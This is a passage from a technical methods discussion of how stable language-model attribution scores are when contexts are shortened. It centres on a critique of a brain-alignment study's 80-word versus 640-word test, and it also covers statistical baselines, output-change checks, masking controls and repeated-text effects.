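We can estimate the IoU that a given rho would normally imply by assuming that the two runs' ranks are related as in a bivariate normal distribution. This means roughly that the rankings agree equally well at the top, middle and bottom. A rho of 0.44 would then imply an IoU of about 0.17 for the top 10% of words, and a rho of 0.8 would imply about 0.40. With 80 words, the runs would share two or three of the top eight in the first case and four or five in the second. For the top half of the words, the implied IoUs are 0.48 and 0.67. An IoU of 0.40 for the top 10% is therefore consistent with a rho of 0.8.

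These figures are for the top 10% of words, but a mass threshold of 10% may select only one word. To use the figures with top-mass sets, we first have to count the words in each set, and the comparison works best when the counts are similar.

If the IoU is higher than expected from rho, the runs agree more on the important words than on the rest. This often happens when attribution is concentrated on a few words. In the earlier example, where the top five of 80 words kept their ranks and the others were in random order, rho averaged 0.18 but the IoU of the top five was 1.

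If the IoU is lower than rho implies, the runs agree on which words are unimportant but not on which matter most. Near-ties among the top words or a large group of words that score near zero in both runs can cause this. It can also come from measurement faults, such as comparing sets of very different sizes or forgetting to restrict the long run to the shared words. We should rule out these faults first. If they don't explain the gap, the model may really be treating different words as important.

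A gap in a single passage is weak evidence either way. With eight words in each set, gaining or losing one shared word changes the IoU by about 0.1, so we should interpret only gaps that remain after averaging over many passages.

### Averages and statistical tests

Before averaging over passages, we should subtract each passage's baseline from its rho and IoU. The baseline has to be specific to the passage because top-mass sets vary in size. If two words carry half of a passage's attribution, the chance level at t = 50% is much lower than if 30 words do.

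We can also use the mismatched passages to test significance. We first pair each long run with its own short run and compute the average agreement. Then we shuffle the short runs among the passages, recompute the average, and repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles whose average agreement is at least as high as the true pairing's. Unlike the hypergeometric test, this test accounts for position.

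A small p-value shows only that some agreement exists. For random orders of 80 words, the average rho over 1,000 independent passages has a standard error of less than 0.004, so an average of 0.02 would be highly significant but too small to matter in practice. Reporting the average and its confidence interval next to the mismatched and repeat-run figures is more informative. If we test many thresholds, some will appear significant by chance. Proietti and colleagues avoid this by testing the area under the IoU curve instead of each threshold.

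The confidence interval has to reflect the number of independent passages. In their study of first tokens, Liu and colleagues generated several pieces of reasoning for each question. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the reasoning for a question together. Treating each piece of reasoning as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. The same method works for attribution if we resample documents and keep all the contexts from each one together.

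Contexts that slide along a single text are a more serious problem. Proietti and colleagues' main text is a 5,176-word book chapter, which participants read at two words per second while a scanner recorded their brain activity every two seconds. Each recording has its own context, which starts only about four words after the previous one, so neighbouring 640-word contexts share more than 99% of their text. The chapter yields about 1,300 such contexts but has room for only eight that don't overlap.

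If agreement varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.006 with 1,300 independent contexts and 0.07 with eight. The true standard error is probably between these two values, because two long contexts can overlap while their last 80 words are entirely different. We can estimate it by dividing the chapter into long blocks and resampling them, but the estimate will be rough with so few blocks. Using more documents reduces the error far more than taking more contexts from the same one.

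## The published test: 640-word against 80-word contexts

Proietti and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know why a language model's internal representations can predict the brain activity of someone reading the same text. Some researchers argue that next-word prediction is a major reason, because models that predict words better also tend to predict brain activity better. Others have found that the match between model and brain activity also depends on grammar and meaning in ways that next-word prediction does not fully explain.

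Attribution allows a word-by-word comparison of BA and NWP. If models match the brain because of the information they use to predict words, the same words should score highly for both. A test in an appendix uses shorter contexts to check whether the attributions depend on the main study's 640-word contexts.

### From brain activity back to words

The recordings come from an older experiment by Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions*. The researchers scanned nine people while they read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time, and kept the data from eight. All the participants had read the books or seen the films, and the researchers reminded them of the story so far. Their brain activity could therefore reflect knowledge from far outside a 640-word context, and shortening the model's context doesn't change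 what they knew.

Proietti and colleagues used five language models with one to two billion parameters. Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama3.2-1B are transformers, the standard design based on attention. Mamba-1.4B uses no attention, and Zamba2-1.2B combines the two designs. For BA, the path from text to brain activity and back has five steps:

1. For each word of the chapter, feed the model the 640 words that end with it, and take the model's representation of that last word at a chosen layer. This is a list of 2,048 numbers.
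2. Average the representations of the four words that appeared during each two-second scan.
3. Join the averages for the previous four scans into one list of 8,192 numbers, because blood flow, which the scanner measures, responds slowly to brain activity.
4. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the activity of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from these numbers. Train it on three-quarters of the chapter and test it on the remaining quarter, or fold, then repeat for the other folds. Each participant has separate regressions.
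5. Compute the mean squared error of the prediction for one scan, and trace it back through the regression and the language model to the words. Each scan's prediction draws on 16 overlapping contexts, so add up each word's scores over all of them.

For NWP, the researchers join the same contexts into one text, have the model predict the next word, and use the loss as the target, so both tasks have the same words available. NWP uses the model's own output layer, whereas BA needs a regression that they train.

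They computed BA attributions at three layers of each model, taking the layer that best predicted brain activity from each of the early, middle and late parts of the network. The overlap with NWP was low, at an IoU of about 0.1 to 0.2 for thresholds up to 10%, but it was above the baseline from 100 pairs of random word sets of the same sizes, drawn for each scan and threshold. NWP gave more weight to words that carry grammatical information, while BA gave more to meaning and to story elements such as characters and actions.

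The low overlap also appeared in a second dataset, of people reading autobiographical stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, and it persisted when the regression used one or two scans instead of four. So different words seem to matter for the two tasks. Even the small overlap may not mean much, because recent words matter more in both tasks and random sets don't account for that.

### What happened with 80 words

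Proietti and colleagues then repeated the full pipeline on the Harry Potter chapter with 80-word contexts. The table compares the results with those for 640 words.

| Finding with 640 words | Result with 80 words |
|---|---|
| Which words matter for NWP | Mostly the same: rho about 0.8, IoU above 0.5 at every threshold |
| Which words matter for BA | Largely different: rho about 0.44, IoU below 0.1 at thresholds under 80% |
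| NWP attribution peaks at both ends of the context | Same shape: a sharp peak on the last five words and a smaller one at the start |
| BA attribution has a broad peak on recent words | Same shape: a peak about 12 words wide |
| BA attribution in Llama3.2-1B rises and falls repeatedly along the context | The oscillation disappears |

The NWP result holds up well, since a rho of 0.8 over 80 words is far above chance. At the lowest thresholds, where a set is often a single word, an IoU above 0.5 means the two runs usually have the same top word. But if that word is nearly always the last one in the context, agreement at low thresholds is little evidence of agreement on the other words.

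For BA, a claim that a particular word matters would depend heavily on the context length. A rho of 0.44 is not negligible, since random orders of 80 words would rarely reach it in even one context. But many words can still change rank at that correlation, and the IoU suggests that few of the most important words stay the same.

The positional profiles stayed similar for both tasks when the context was shortened, even though the importance of individual words did not for BA. The method itself may produce part of the BA profile. Each scan's prediction uses the representations of the 16 most recent words, and each of those words is the last word of one of the contexts. If the last word of a context tends to score highly, adding up the 16 contexts will turn a sharp peak into one up to 16 words wide. The window is the same width in the long and short runs, so the peak should be about as wide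 in both. Comparing the peak for one scan with the peak for four would show how much of its width comes from the window.

### The pattern that disappeared

In the main study, Llama3.2-1B's BA attributions had several separate peaks at different distances from the end of the context, while the other models had smoother profiles. The pattern looked reliable by the usual standards because it appeared with both gradient × input and integrated gradients, in all eight participants, and even among the few words that carried the top 10% of the attribution.

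These checks all used the same model, chapter and context length, so they could not show whether the oscillation depended on the text or the length. Agreement between participants is particularly weak evidence because they all read the same words. Proietti and colleagues found no such oscillation with 80-word contexts, in the *Moth Radio Hour* stories, or in Qwen2-1.5B, a model that shares several design features with Llama3.2-1B. They concluded that the oscillation may depend on the text and the context, and is not a direct consequence of Llama's architecture.

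The 80-word test is less decisive than it looks, because an 80-word context is too short to have peaks 200 or 400 words back. The informative comparison is between the 80-word run and the last 80 words of the 640-word run. If the longer run has several peaks in those last 80 words and the shorter run has none, the additional context affects how the model uses recent words. Runs with 160 and 320 words would also show the context length at which the oscillation begins.

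### Does brain alignment use context more flexibly?

Proietti and colleagues conclude that NWP depends on a small group of nearby words that hardly changes, whereas BA uses the context more broadly and flexibly. On this view, BA has low agreement because the model uses the remaining words differently once the earlier ones are removed.

The best evidence for this is the gap between the two values of rho. Both values cover only the last 80 words, so the difference in context length can't have lowered rho by adding words to the ranking. Brain alignment also clearly benefits from distant text. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, used the same recordings and the same five models, and found that alignment in the middle layers grew as contexts lengthened. They also compared 640-word with five-word contexts. The share of explained variation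 in brain activity that only the 640-word context could account for was largest in the middle layers.

However, this doesn't show that removing distant text changes how the last 80 words rank in importance. The model could lose the contribution of the earlier words and still use the last 80 exactly as before. BA would then get worse, but rho would be 1.

"Flexible" can also mean either that BA spreads attribution over many words, which Proietti and colleagues measured directly in the middle and late layers, or that a word's importance depends on the rest of the context. Spread-out attribution could lower rho even without that dependence, because many words would then have similar scores and small disturbances could reorder them. It would help to know whether the words that changed rank in BA started with nearly equal scores.

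The gap between NWP's agreement of 0.8 and BA's 0.44 may also be partly due to position. Suppose the NWP ranking in each run correlates at 0.8 with how recent the words are. Controlling for recency with the partial correlation described earlier would then lower NWP's agreement between runs from 0.8 to 0.44. If BA's ranking correlated at 0.5 with recency in each run, its agreement would fall from 0.44 to 0.25. BA would still be less stable, but the gap would shrink from 0.36 to 0.19. These correlations with recency are hypothetical, and the real ones could make the gap larger or smaller. Proietti and colleagues don't report an adjusted rho or the agreement between mismatched passages.

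### The refitted brain model

A more serious problem is that the 80-word run used a different brain model as well as a shorter context. Proietti and colleagues report more than five hours of brain-model training for each language model in this test, so they fitted new regressions to the 80-word representations. For NWP, the output layer was the same in both runs.

This matters because BA attributions pass through the regression. Its weights determine which features of the language model's representation affect the predicted brain activity, and therefore which words get high scores. If the weights change, the word scores can change even if the language model processes every word as before.

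The weights could change a lot because the regression has 8,192 inputs for each voxel, while three-quarters of the chapter provides only about 970 scans. Without the penalty on large weights, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. The penalty narrows these to one, but a modest change in the inputs can produce a rather different set.

The recordings are also noisy. In the 2025 study of context lengths, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was only about 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the layer and context length. A correlation of 0.08 means the predictions account for less than 1% of the variation. When the signal is this weak, noise strongly influences the fitted weights.

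The choice of layer may also have changed. The pipeline selects the layers that best predict brain activity, and these might differ with 80-word contexts. Proietti and colleagues don't say whether they kept the original layers. If they selected them again, some of the BA comparisons may be between different layers, which isn't a problem for NWP.

### Which words went into the sets?

Proietti and colleagues say that they restricted rho to the last 80 words of the long contexts, but they don't say whether they did the same for IoU. Neither possibility fits the results well.

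Suppose first that the sets included only words from the 80-word context. An IoU below 0.1 is then worse than chance if each set contains more than about 15 words, and impossible if each contains 44 or more, because the sets would have to overlap too much. Yet the IoU for BA stays below 0.1 at every threshold under 80%, even though reaching 70% of the attribution should take many words if BA spreads it broadly.

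BA favours recent words at both context lengths, which would put many of the important words in the same small region, although its attribution might be more concentrated within the last 80 words than over the whole context. If each run chose ten words at random from the last 20, the IoU would be about 0.33. The rho of 0.44 also suggests some overlap. By the rough conversion given earlier, it implies an IoU of about 0.17 for the top tenth of the words and 0.48 for the top half.

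Suppose they used all 640 words of the long run. The low BA figure is much easier to explain in that case, because the difference in set sizes limits the IoU to 0.125 when attribution is evenly spread. The real limit is probably higher on average, because contexts are shorter at the start of each fold. If contexts never reach back into the previous fold, about half of the long-run contexts have fewer than 640 words, and the average limit is about 0.25. Joining the contexts of four scans raises it slightly more. Even so, an IoU below 0.1 would no longer be surprising, and much of the low overlap would reflect the number of words available.

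But the same calculation makes the NWP result hard to explain. NWP's IoU is above 0.5 at every threshold, including 98%. The short run's set can contain at most about 80 words, so an IoU above 0.5 requires the long run's set to contain fewer than about 160, or a quarter of a full-length context. That quarter would have to hold 98% of the attribution. In their main results, however, Proietti and colleagues report that the sets for the two tasks converge at 98% because they include most of the context. If the long run's sets cover even half of each context, the highest possible IoU averages about 0.42, after allowing for the shorter contexts at the start of each fold.

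So the NWP figures seem to come from a restricted comparison and the BA figures from an unrestricted one, perhaps because the researchers built the two sets differently. Negative scores could also be the cause. If the running total included them, a few large positive scores could reach a high threshold, and an IoU below 0.1 would not be below chance for such small sets. But then the sets at the 98% threshold should be small in the main results too. Attribution may also be much more concentrated in the models used for this test than it is on average across all the models.

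Checking the code that Proietti and colleagues link to should settle the question. Checking the right-hand end of their IoU curve should too, provided that nearly all the words have positive scores. Until someone checks, the IoU for BA is weak evidence about how flexibly the model uses context, and the rho values deserve more weight.

At thresholds up to 10%, the IoU between BA and NWP in the long run is 0.1 to 0.2, while the IoU between BA in the long run and BA in the short run is below 0.1. Read literally, these values would have an odd consequence for the main study, because BA's important words would overlap more with NWP's than with BA's own at another context length. If the comparison between the long and short runs was unrestricted, this may be because BA and NWP draw on the same 640 words in the long run.

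### Two models and one method

The running times listed for the 80-word test cover only Llama3.2-1B and Gemma-2B, and only gradient × input. Llama3.2-1B is a risky choice for judging BA because its oscillating pattern made it unlike the other models at 640 words. If losing that pattern reordered the last 80 words, the average agreement would fall, and an average over two models could be far from typical. Reporting rho separately for Llama and Gemma would show whether this happened.

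The first version of the study relied mainly on gradient × input, while the revised version of October 2026 relies on integrated gradients. The figures for the 80-word test are the same in both versions, so the revised study's main results and its context-length test appear to use different methods. Integrated gradients might be more or less stable than gradient × input when the context changes.

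The listed running times for NWP are also odd. They are 22 minutes 58 seconds for Llama and 8 minutes 26 seconds for Gemma, the same as with the full contexts, although a model should process 80 words faster than 640. This is probably a copying error. If the researchers had compared the long run with itself, rho would have been 1, and the NWP profile would not have a peak 75 to 80 words from the end.

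Proietti and colleagues give no confidence intervals for rho or IoU in this test. All the contexts come from one chapter, so the uncertainty could be large. They could repeat the test on the *Moth Radio Hour* stories, which would provide 11 separate texts.

### Comparisons that would decide

The four comparisons in the table could show whether BA's low rho comes from how the language model uses context or from refitting the brain model.

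| Comparison | If the model uses the words differently | If refitting is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| BA in the long and short runs at the start of each fold, where the contexts are identical | Rho close to 1 | Rho well below 1 |
| BA in the long run and in an 80-word run that keeps the long run's brain model | Rho stays near 0.44 | Rho rises well above 0.44 |
| BA in two 640-word runs, with brain models fitted to different parts of the chapter | Rho well above 0.44 | Rho near 0.44 |
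| NWP in the long and short runs, using a linear predictor refitted at each length | Rho stays near 0.8 | Rho falls towards 0.44 |

The first comparison may need no new computation. If contexts don't reach back beyond the start of a fold, the language model receives the same text in both runs for the first 80 words of each fold. Only the brain model then differs, apart from a possible change of layer. This applies to about 6% of the scans, or roughly 80, which is enough for a first estimate.

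In the second comparison, a low rho could mean only that the long run's brain model predicts badly from short contexts. We can check by running the 640-word contexts through the brain model fitted to 80-word ones. If that changes the word scores as much as shortening the context does, much of the disagreement comes from the brain model.

For the third comparison, cross-validation provides four brain models per participant, each trained on a different three-quarters of the chapter. But each scan was left out of the training data for only one of them. Comparing two models that were both trained without the scan would require setting its fold aside and fitting them to different parts of the other three folds. Less training data would make both models noisier, so rho would probably be too low to serve as an upper limit.

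In the fourth comparison, NWP would rely on a trained regression, as BA does. We would replace the model's output layer with a ridge regression that predicts a numerical description of the next word, such as its embedding, from the same layers and the same 970 or so scans. A drop in rho from 0.8 to about 0.5 would suggest that most of the gap between the tasks comes from the trained regression.

The IoU is simpler to fix. We would recompute it for both tasks over the last 80 words only, report how many words each set contains, and subtract the agreement expected by chance. If BA's IoU then rises to between about 0.2 and 0.5, as we would expect from a rho of 0.44, the published figure was mostly due to set size.

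The appendix also does not report the overlap between BA and NWP with 80-word contexts, which is the comparison most relevant to the main study. The words most important for BA could change with context length and still differ from those most important for NWP at both lengths. In that case, the main conclusion would hold even though the word-level results for BA would not.

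## Telling a change in the model from a change in the explanation

The low agreement for BA in the brain study could mean that the models rely on different words when the context is shorter, or that the scores are too unreliable to show which words they rely on. High agreement is ambiguous too, because a method can make the same mistake at both context lengths. There are four combinations:

| | Scores are accurate | Scores are inaccurate |
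|---|---|---|
| High agreement | The model relies on the same words at both lengths | The method makes the same mistake twice, for example by always favouring recent words |
| Low agreement | The model relies on different words after the cut | Noise, or an error that depends on length, reorders the words |

Rho and IoU measure how much the importance scores changed, but not whether the model's use of the words changed. Repeat runs don't settle this. Proietti and colleagues found an IoU of about 1 when they ran their gradient × input pipeline with three random seeds, but a method with so little randomness also repeats its errors. We need evidence that doesn't come from the scores, such as whether the model's output changed and how much it worsens when we replace particular words.

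### Did the output change?

The easiest check is to record the target in both runs for every passage, for instance the log-probability of "21 yards" or the loss on the next word. This covers only one word or response, so it is also worth comparing the probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, do this with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

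JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), with m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the next-token probabilities in the long and short runs, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all tokens. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and, with natural logarithms, 0.83 if the two runs give probability to entirely different tokens. If there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one falls from 90% to 80%, the distance is 0.10. If it falls from 90% to 67%, the distance is 0.20.

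Vakilian and colleagues treat a distance of up to 0.1 or 0.2 as a match, depending on how strict they want to be. They use a threshold of 0.6 to detect predictions that need more than the last 32 tokens. They first keep only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, so we may need to adjust the thresholds if we compare the full lists.

We can then divide the passages into those where the outputs match and those where they differ, and report rho and IoU for each group. If agreement is high in the first group and low in the second, the model has probably changed how it uses the words in the second group. If agreement is equally low in both, the scores are more likely to be unreliable. Each group needs its own chance level and mismatched-passage baseline, because the last few words may determine the prediction in most of the matching passages, and their position alone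 would then raise agreement in that group.

We should compare outputs passage by passage, because averages can hide large changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others. Because they sampled the answers, accuracy on some questions would have appeared to change by chance. They estimated this effect by simulating the comparison using only answers given without the extra text, and subtracted it. We need a similar correction if we compare sampled answers, but not if we compare probabilities directly.

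When the output does change, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may have fewer distractions. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated the two by shortening the same prompts in two ways. One of the tests, BABILong, hides simple facts in long passages from books and asks about those facts. When Arjmandi cut out the middle of each prompt and left a quarter of the text, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.72 to 0.28. When the cut removed only irrelevant text, Opus's score was about 0.73, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

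We could apply the same idea to attribution by shortening the report in the football example but keeping every sentence about Rackers' field goals. If the answer and its probability stay the same while the scores of those sentences change a lot, we have more reason to doubt the scores. This works only if we know which sentences matter, and that is harder to tell in a chapter of a novel.

### How much context prediction needs

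In most passages, a model should predict the same next word from the shortened context as from the full one. Vakilian and colleagues define the minimal context length as the smallest number of final tokens from which a model predicts the actual next token with a probability at least 20 percentage points above that of the second most likely token. They tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on stories, news, encyclopedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens, roughly the length of an 80-word context.

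This figure covers only predictions the models made correctly and confidently, so it leaves out the hardest cases. Matching the full-context probabilities of all candidate tokens, not just the top one, took more text. With the strict limit of 0.1 on the Jensen-Shannon distance, many predictions needed either a small part of the text or nearly all of it, especially in shorter documents.

Few words seem to depend on very distant text. Vakilian and colleagues cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that only a small fraction of tokens benefit from more than 2,000 tokens of context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies such tokens in long government reports by comparing a model's loss on each token with the full context and with a local chunk of 4,000 tokens. A token counts as needing distant context if the full context lowers its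 loss by more than 2, which makes it over seven times as likely, and the model predicts it reasonably well with that context.

More words would depend on text more than 80 words back than on text more than 2,000 tokens back, but the average over a whole document will still mostly reflect words that are easy to predict from nearby text, so the high NWP agreement in the brain study is not surprising. To test whether attributions remain stable when distant text matters, we should use a similar rule to include more passages where the loss rises sharply after the cut.

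By contrast, Proietti and colleagues (2025) found that BA in the middle layers keeps rising up to 640 words of context, although earlier studies of older models found that it levelled off or fell beyond about 500. We should therefore expect some change in the attributions, though not necessarily in how the last 80 words rank.

The late layers offer more direct evidence. The share of explained variation in brain activity that only the five-word contexts could account for was largest in those layers. This suggests that the late layers lose some information about the last few words that is useful for predicting brain activity when the models are given 640 words. The models therefore seem to represent recent words differently in a longer context. It is unknown how much of that difference arises between 80 and 640 words.

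BA's target is the squared error between predicted and recorded activity. Most of that error is noise in the recordings, so it can stay almost the same even if the predictions change completely. A better way to check whether BA's output changed is to correlate the two runs' predicted activity across voxels for each scan, ideally using the same brain model in both.

### The same output from different words

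Matching outputs don't prove that the model relied on the same words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a classifier with two labels would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were random.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a two-part model. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone, so we know which words the classification used. They then replaced up to 10% of the words with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. In 31.8% of the reviews, the new selection had no words in common with the old one, even counting synonyms as the same word. With up to 20% of the words replaced, this rose to 50.5%. In these reviews, an attribution method would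 have been right to give high scores to completely different words after the replacements.

Shortening the context should produce fewer such cases than a deliberate search would. Comparing probabilities is also a stricter test than comparing labels. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, since the model's reasoning is likely to be less stable there. In the experiment with made-up words, changes did tend to be larger on questions the models were unsure about beforehand, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

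We also can't tell whether the model or the explanation changed by checking whether the scores look sensible. When Ju and colleagues removed the questions from a reading comprehension test, their model still gave its original answer 64% of the time. Low scores for the question's words would look wrong to most people, but they could accurately describe this model.

### Testing the scores where the answer is known

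If we know which words contain the answer, we can check whether those words get high importance scores. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-3 8B to find several pieces of information scattered through a long text. The model answered correctly both when it replied directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. They computed the scores with AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network's layers.

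As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Pan and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, the proportion of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10%. This rate fell from 26% with direct answers to 9% with reasoning. Random scores would recover 10%, so with reasoning the method was no better than chance at finding the words that contained the answer.

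The scores may be right about the answer's immediate source. The model may have copied the answer from its own reasoning, and Pan and colleagues regard the concentration on nearby text as expected. But the scores would mislead anyone who wanted to know which part of the document the answer depended on. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, addresses this by working backwards. It attributes the answer to all the earlier text, then attributes the high-scoring reasoning tokens to the text before them.

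Adding reasoning differs from adding more of a document, but we can adapt the test. We plant a fact in the last 80 words, ask a question that only this fact can answer, and compute the recovery rate with the long context and with the short one. If the model answers correctly both times but recovery is much lower with the long context, the scores are less reliable at that length.

One result in the brain study also suggests that the scores may be unreliable. The oscillation in Llama's BA attributions disappeared with 80-word contexts, but it also largely disappeared with the full 640 words when Proietti and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which they explain averages away fine fluctuations and keeps the broad pattern. The oscillation may therefore reflect how the slopes behave at one exact input more than which words the model depends on. To test this, one could replace the words at the peaks,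 then the same number of words between the peaks, and compare the damage.

### Masking words in both runs

We can also use a masking test of this kind to explain a disagreement between context lengths, provided that we mask the same words in both runs. In the eight-word example, the top-mass sets at a threshold of 75% share H, D and G, but F is only in the long-context set and A is only in the short-context set, so F and A are the words to test. The table shows how to interpret the results for F.

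| Damage from masking F in the long run | Damage in the short run | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The model relies on F only when it has the longer context |
| Large | Large | The short run's scores underrate F |
| Small | Small | The long run's scores overrate F, or other words carry the same information |
| Small | Large | The scores for F are wrong in both runs |

For A, we swap the two runs. In real texts, we would mask together all the words that are important in only one run, since masking a single word may have too small an effect to measure.

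Whether the effect of masking a word counts as large depends on how large the effect of masking other words would be. For example, in the October 2025 version of the brain study, Proietti and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words with random words from the same chapter. Replacing the top 1% more than doubled the loss for next-word prediction and lowered the correlation with brain activity by almost 100%. They concluded that these words were critical for both tasks.

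The October 2026 version adds a control that replaces randomly chosen words with others of the same part of speech. For NWP, this did only minor damage, which supports the original conclusion. For BA, it also did large damage. Replacing the top-scoring words was at least as harmful, and the difference was statistically significant in some cases, but the collapse alone was not evidence that the scores had found the critical words.

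Proietti and colleagues take the damage from random replacement as a sign that BA depends on many words at once. That could explain the effect of replacing many words, but if hundreds of words each contribute a little, replacing a few should do little harm. The brain model may also predict poorly from any altered text because it was trained only on intact text. In addition, the correlations are so low to begin with that both kinds of masking may push them close to zero, making a difference between the two hard to detect. Milder changes, such as replacing one word at a time, might make that difference easier to see.

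Even for NWP, the control could be stricter. The top-scoring words are mostly recent ones, while words chosen at random from a 640-word context are mostly far from the end. Masking the last few words might do as much damage as masking the top-scoring ones. To test whether the scores add anything beyond position, we should choose control words that are about as far from the end as the top-scoring ones. We also need separate controls for each run, because replacing five words alters a much larger part of an 80-word context than of a 640-word one.

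The result of a masking test also depends on how the test replaces words. Ju and colleagues argue that a masking test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are, not whether either is right. They compared three methods on film reviews. One scores words by deleting them, another by substituting likely alternatives, and the third by replacing them with blank padding tokens. Each did best when the test changed words in much the same way.

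This is less of a problem when we compare two context lengths, because both runs use the same attribution method. But if we compute the scores by deleting words, a test that deletes single words just repeats the calculation. It is safer to test with a different kind of replacement, and to trust the result only if a second kind gives a similar one.

### When the text repeats itself

Credit can also move between words when the text contains the same information twice. Suppose a name appears near the start of a 640-word context and again in the last 80 words, and either mention is enough for the model to predict the name. Cutting the first mention leaves the same information in the context, but it can change the second mention's score.

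*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect for leave-one-out, another name for scoring by removal. If two passages each lead the model to the same answer, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores. The paper contrasts this with Shapley values, which average how much each passage increases the probability of the answer over every order in which the passages can be added. It also discusses a simpler method that tests each passage on its own.

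For two mentions of a name that are fully interchangeable, and a total effect of 1, the later mention gets these scores:

| Method | Both mentions present | After cutting the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each mention on its own | 1 | 1 |

With leave-one-out, the name could go from the bottom of the ranking to the top. With Shapley values, its score doubles, which may be enough to move it past other words. Testing each mention on its own gives a stable score here but fails when the answer requires combining passages. In Wang and colleagues' example, neither "Alice is taller than Bob" nor "Bob is taller than Charlie" alone is enough to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

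Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, warn that rewording or reordering repeated material can shift attribution scores even when the output stays the same. They propose scoring each part of the context by how much information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the context. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero. They also state that adding redundant text doesn't change the original text's scores, but this can't be true when the added text is a duplicate. If a name has a positive score and we add a second mention that makes the first unnecessary, the first mention's score must drop to zero. Cutting the second mention restores that score, so these scores are as sensitive to a context cut as leave-one-out.

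Repetition can also make a masking test misleading. Suppose a word appears twice in the long context, and shortening the context removes the earlier mention. Masking the later mention may then do little damage in the long context but a lot in the short one, which looks as if the model has started to rely on a new word. To check, we can mask both mentions together in the long context. If this does far more damage than masking either one alone, the model could use either mention when the other was missing.

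We can then treat the two mentions as one unit when we compare the runs. With Shapley values, their scores in the long-context run add up to 1, the same as in the short-context run. With leave-one-out, the sum would still be zero, so we have to remove both mentions at once and score them together.
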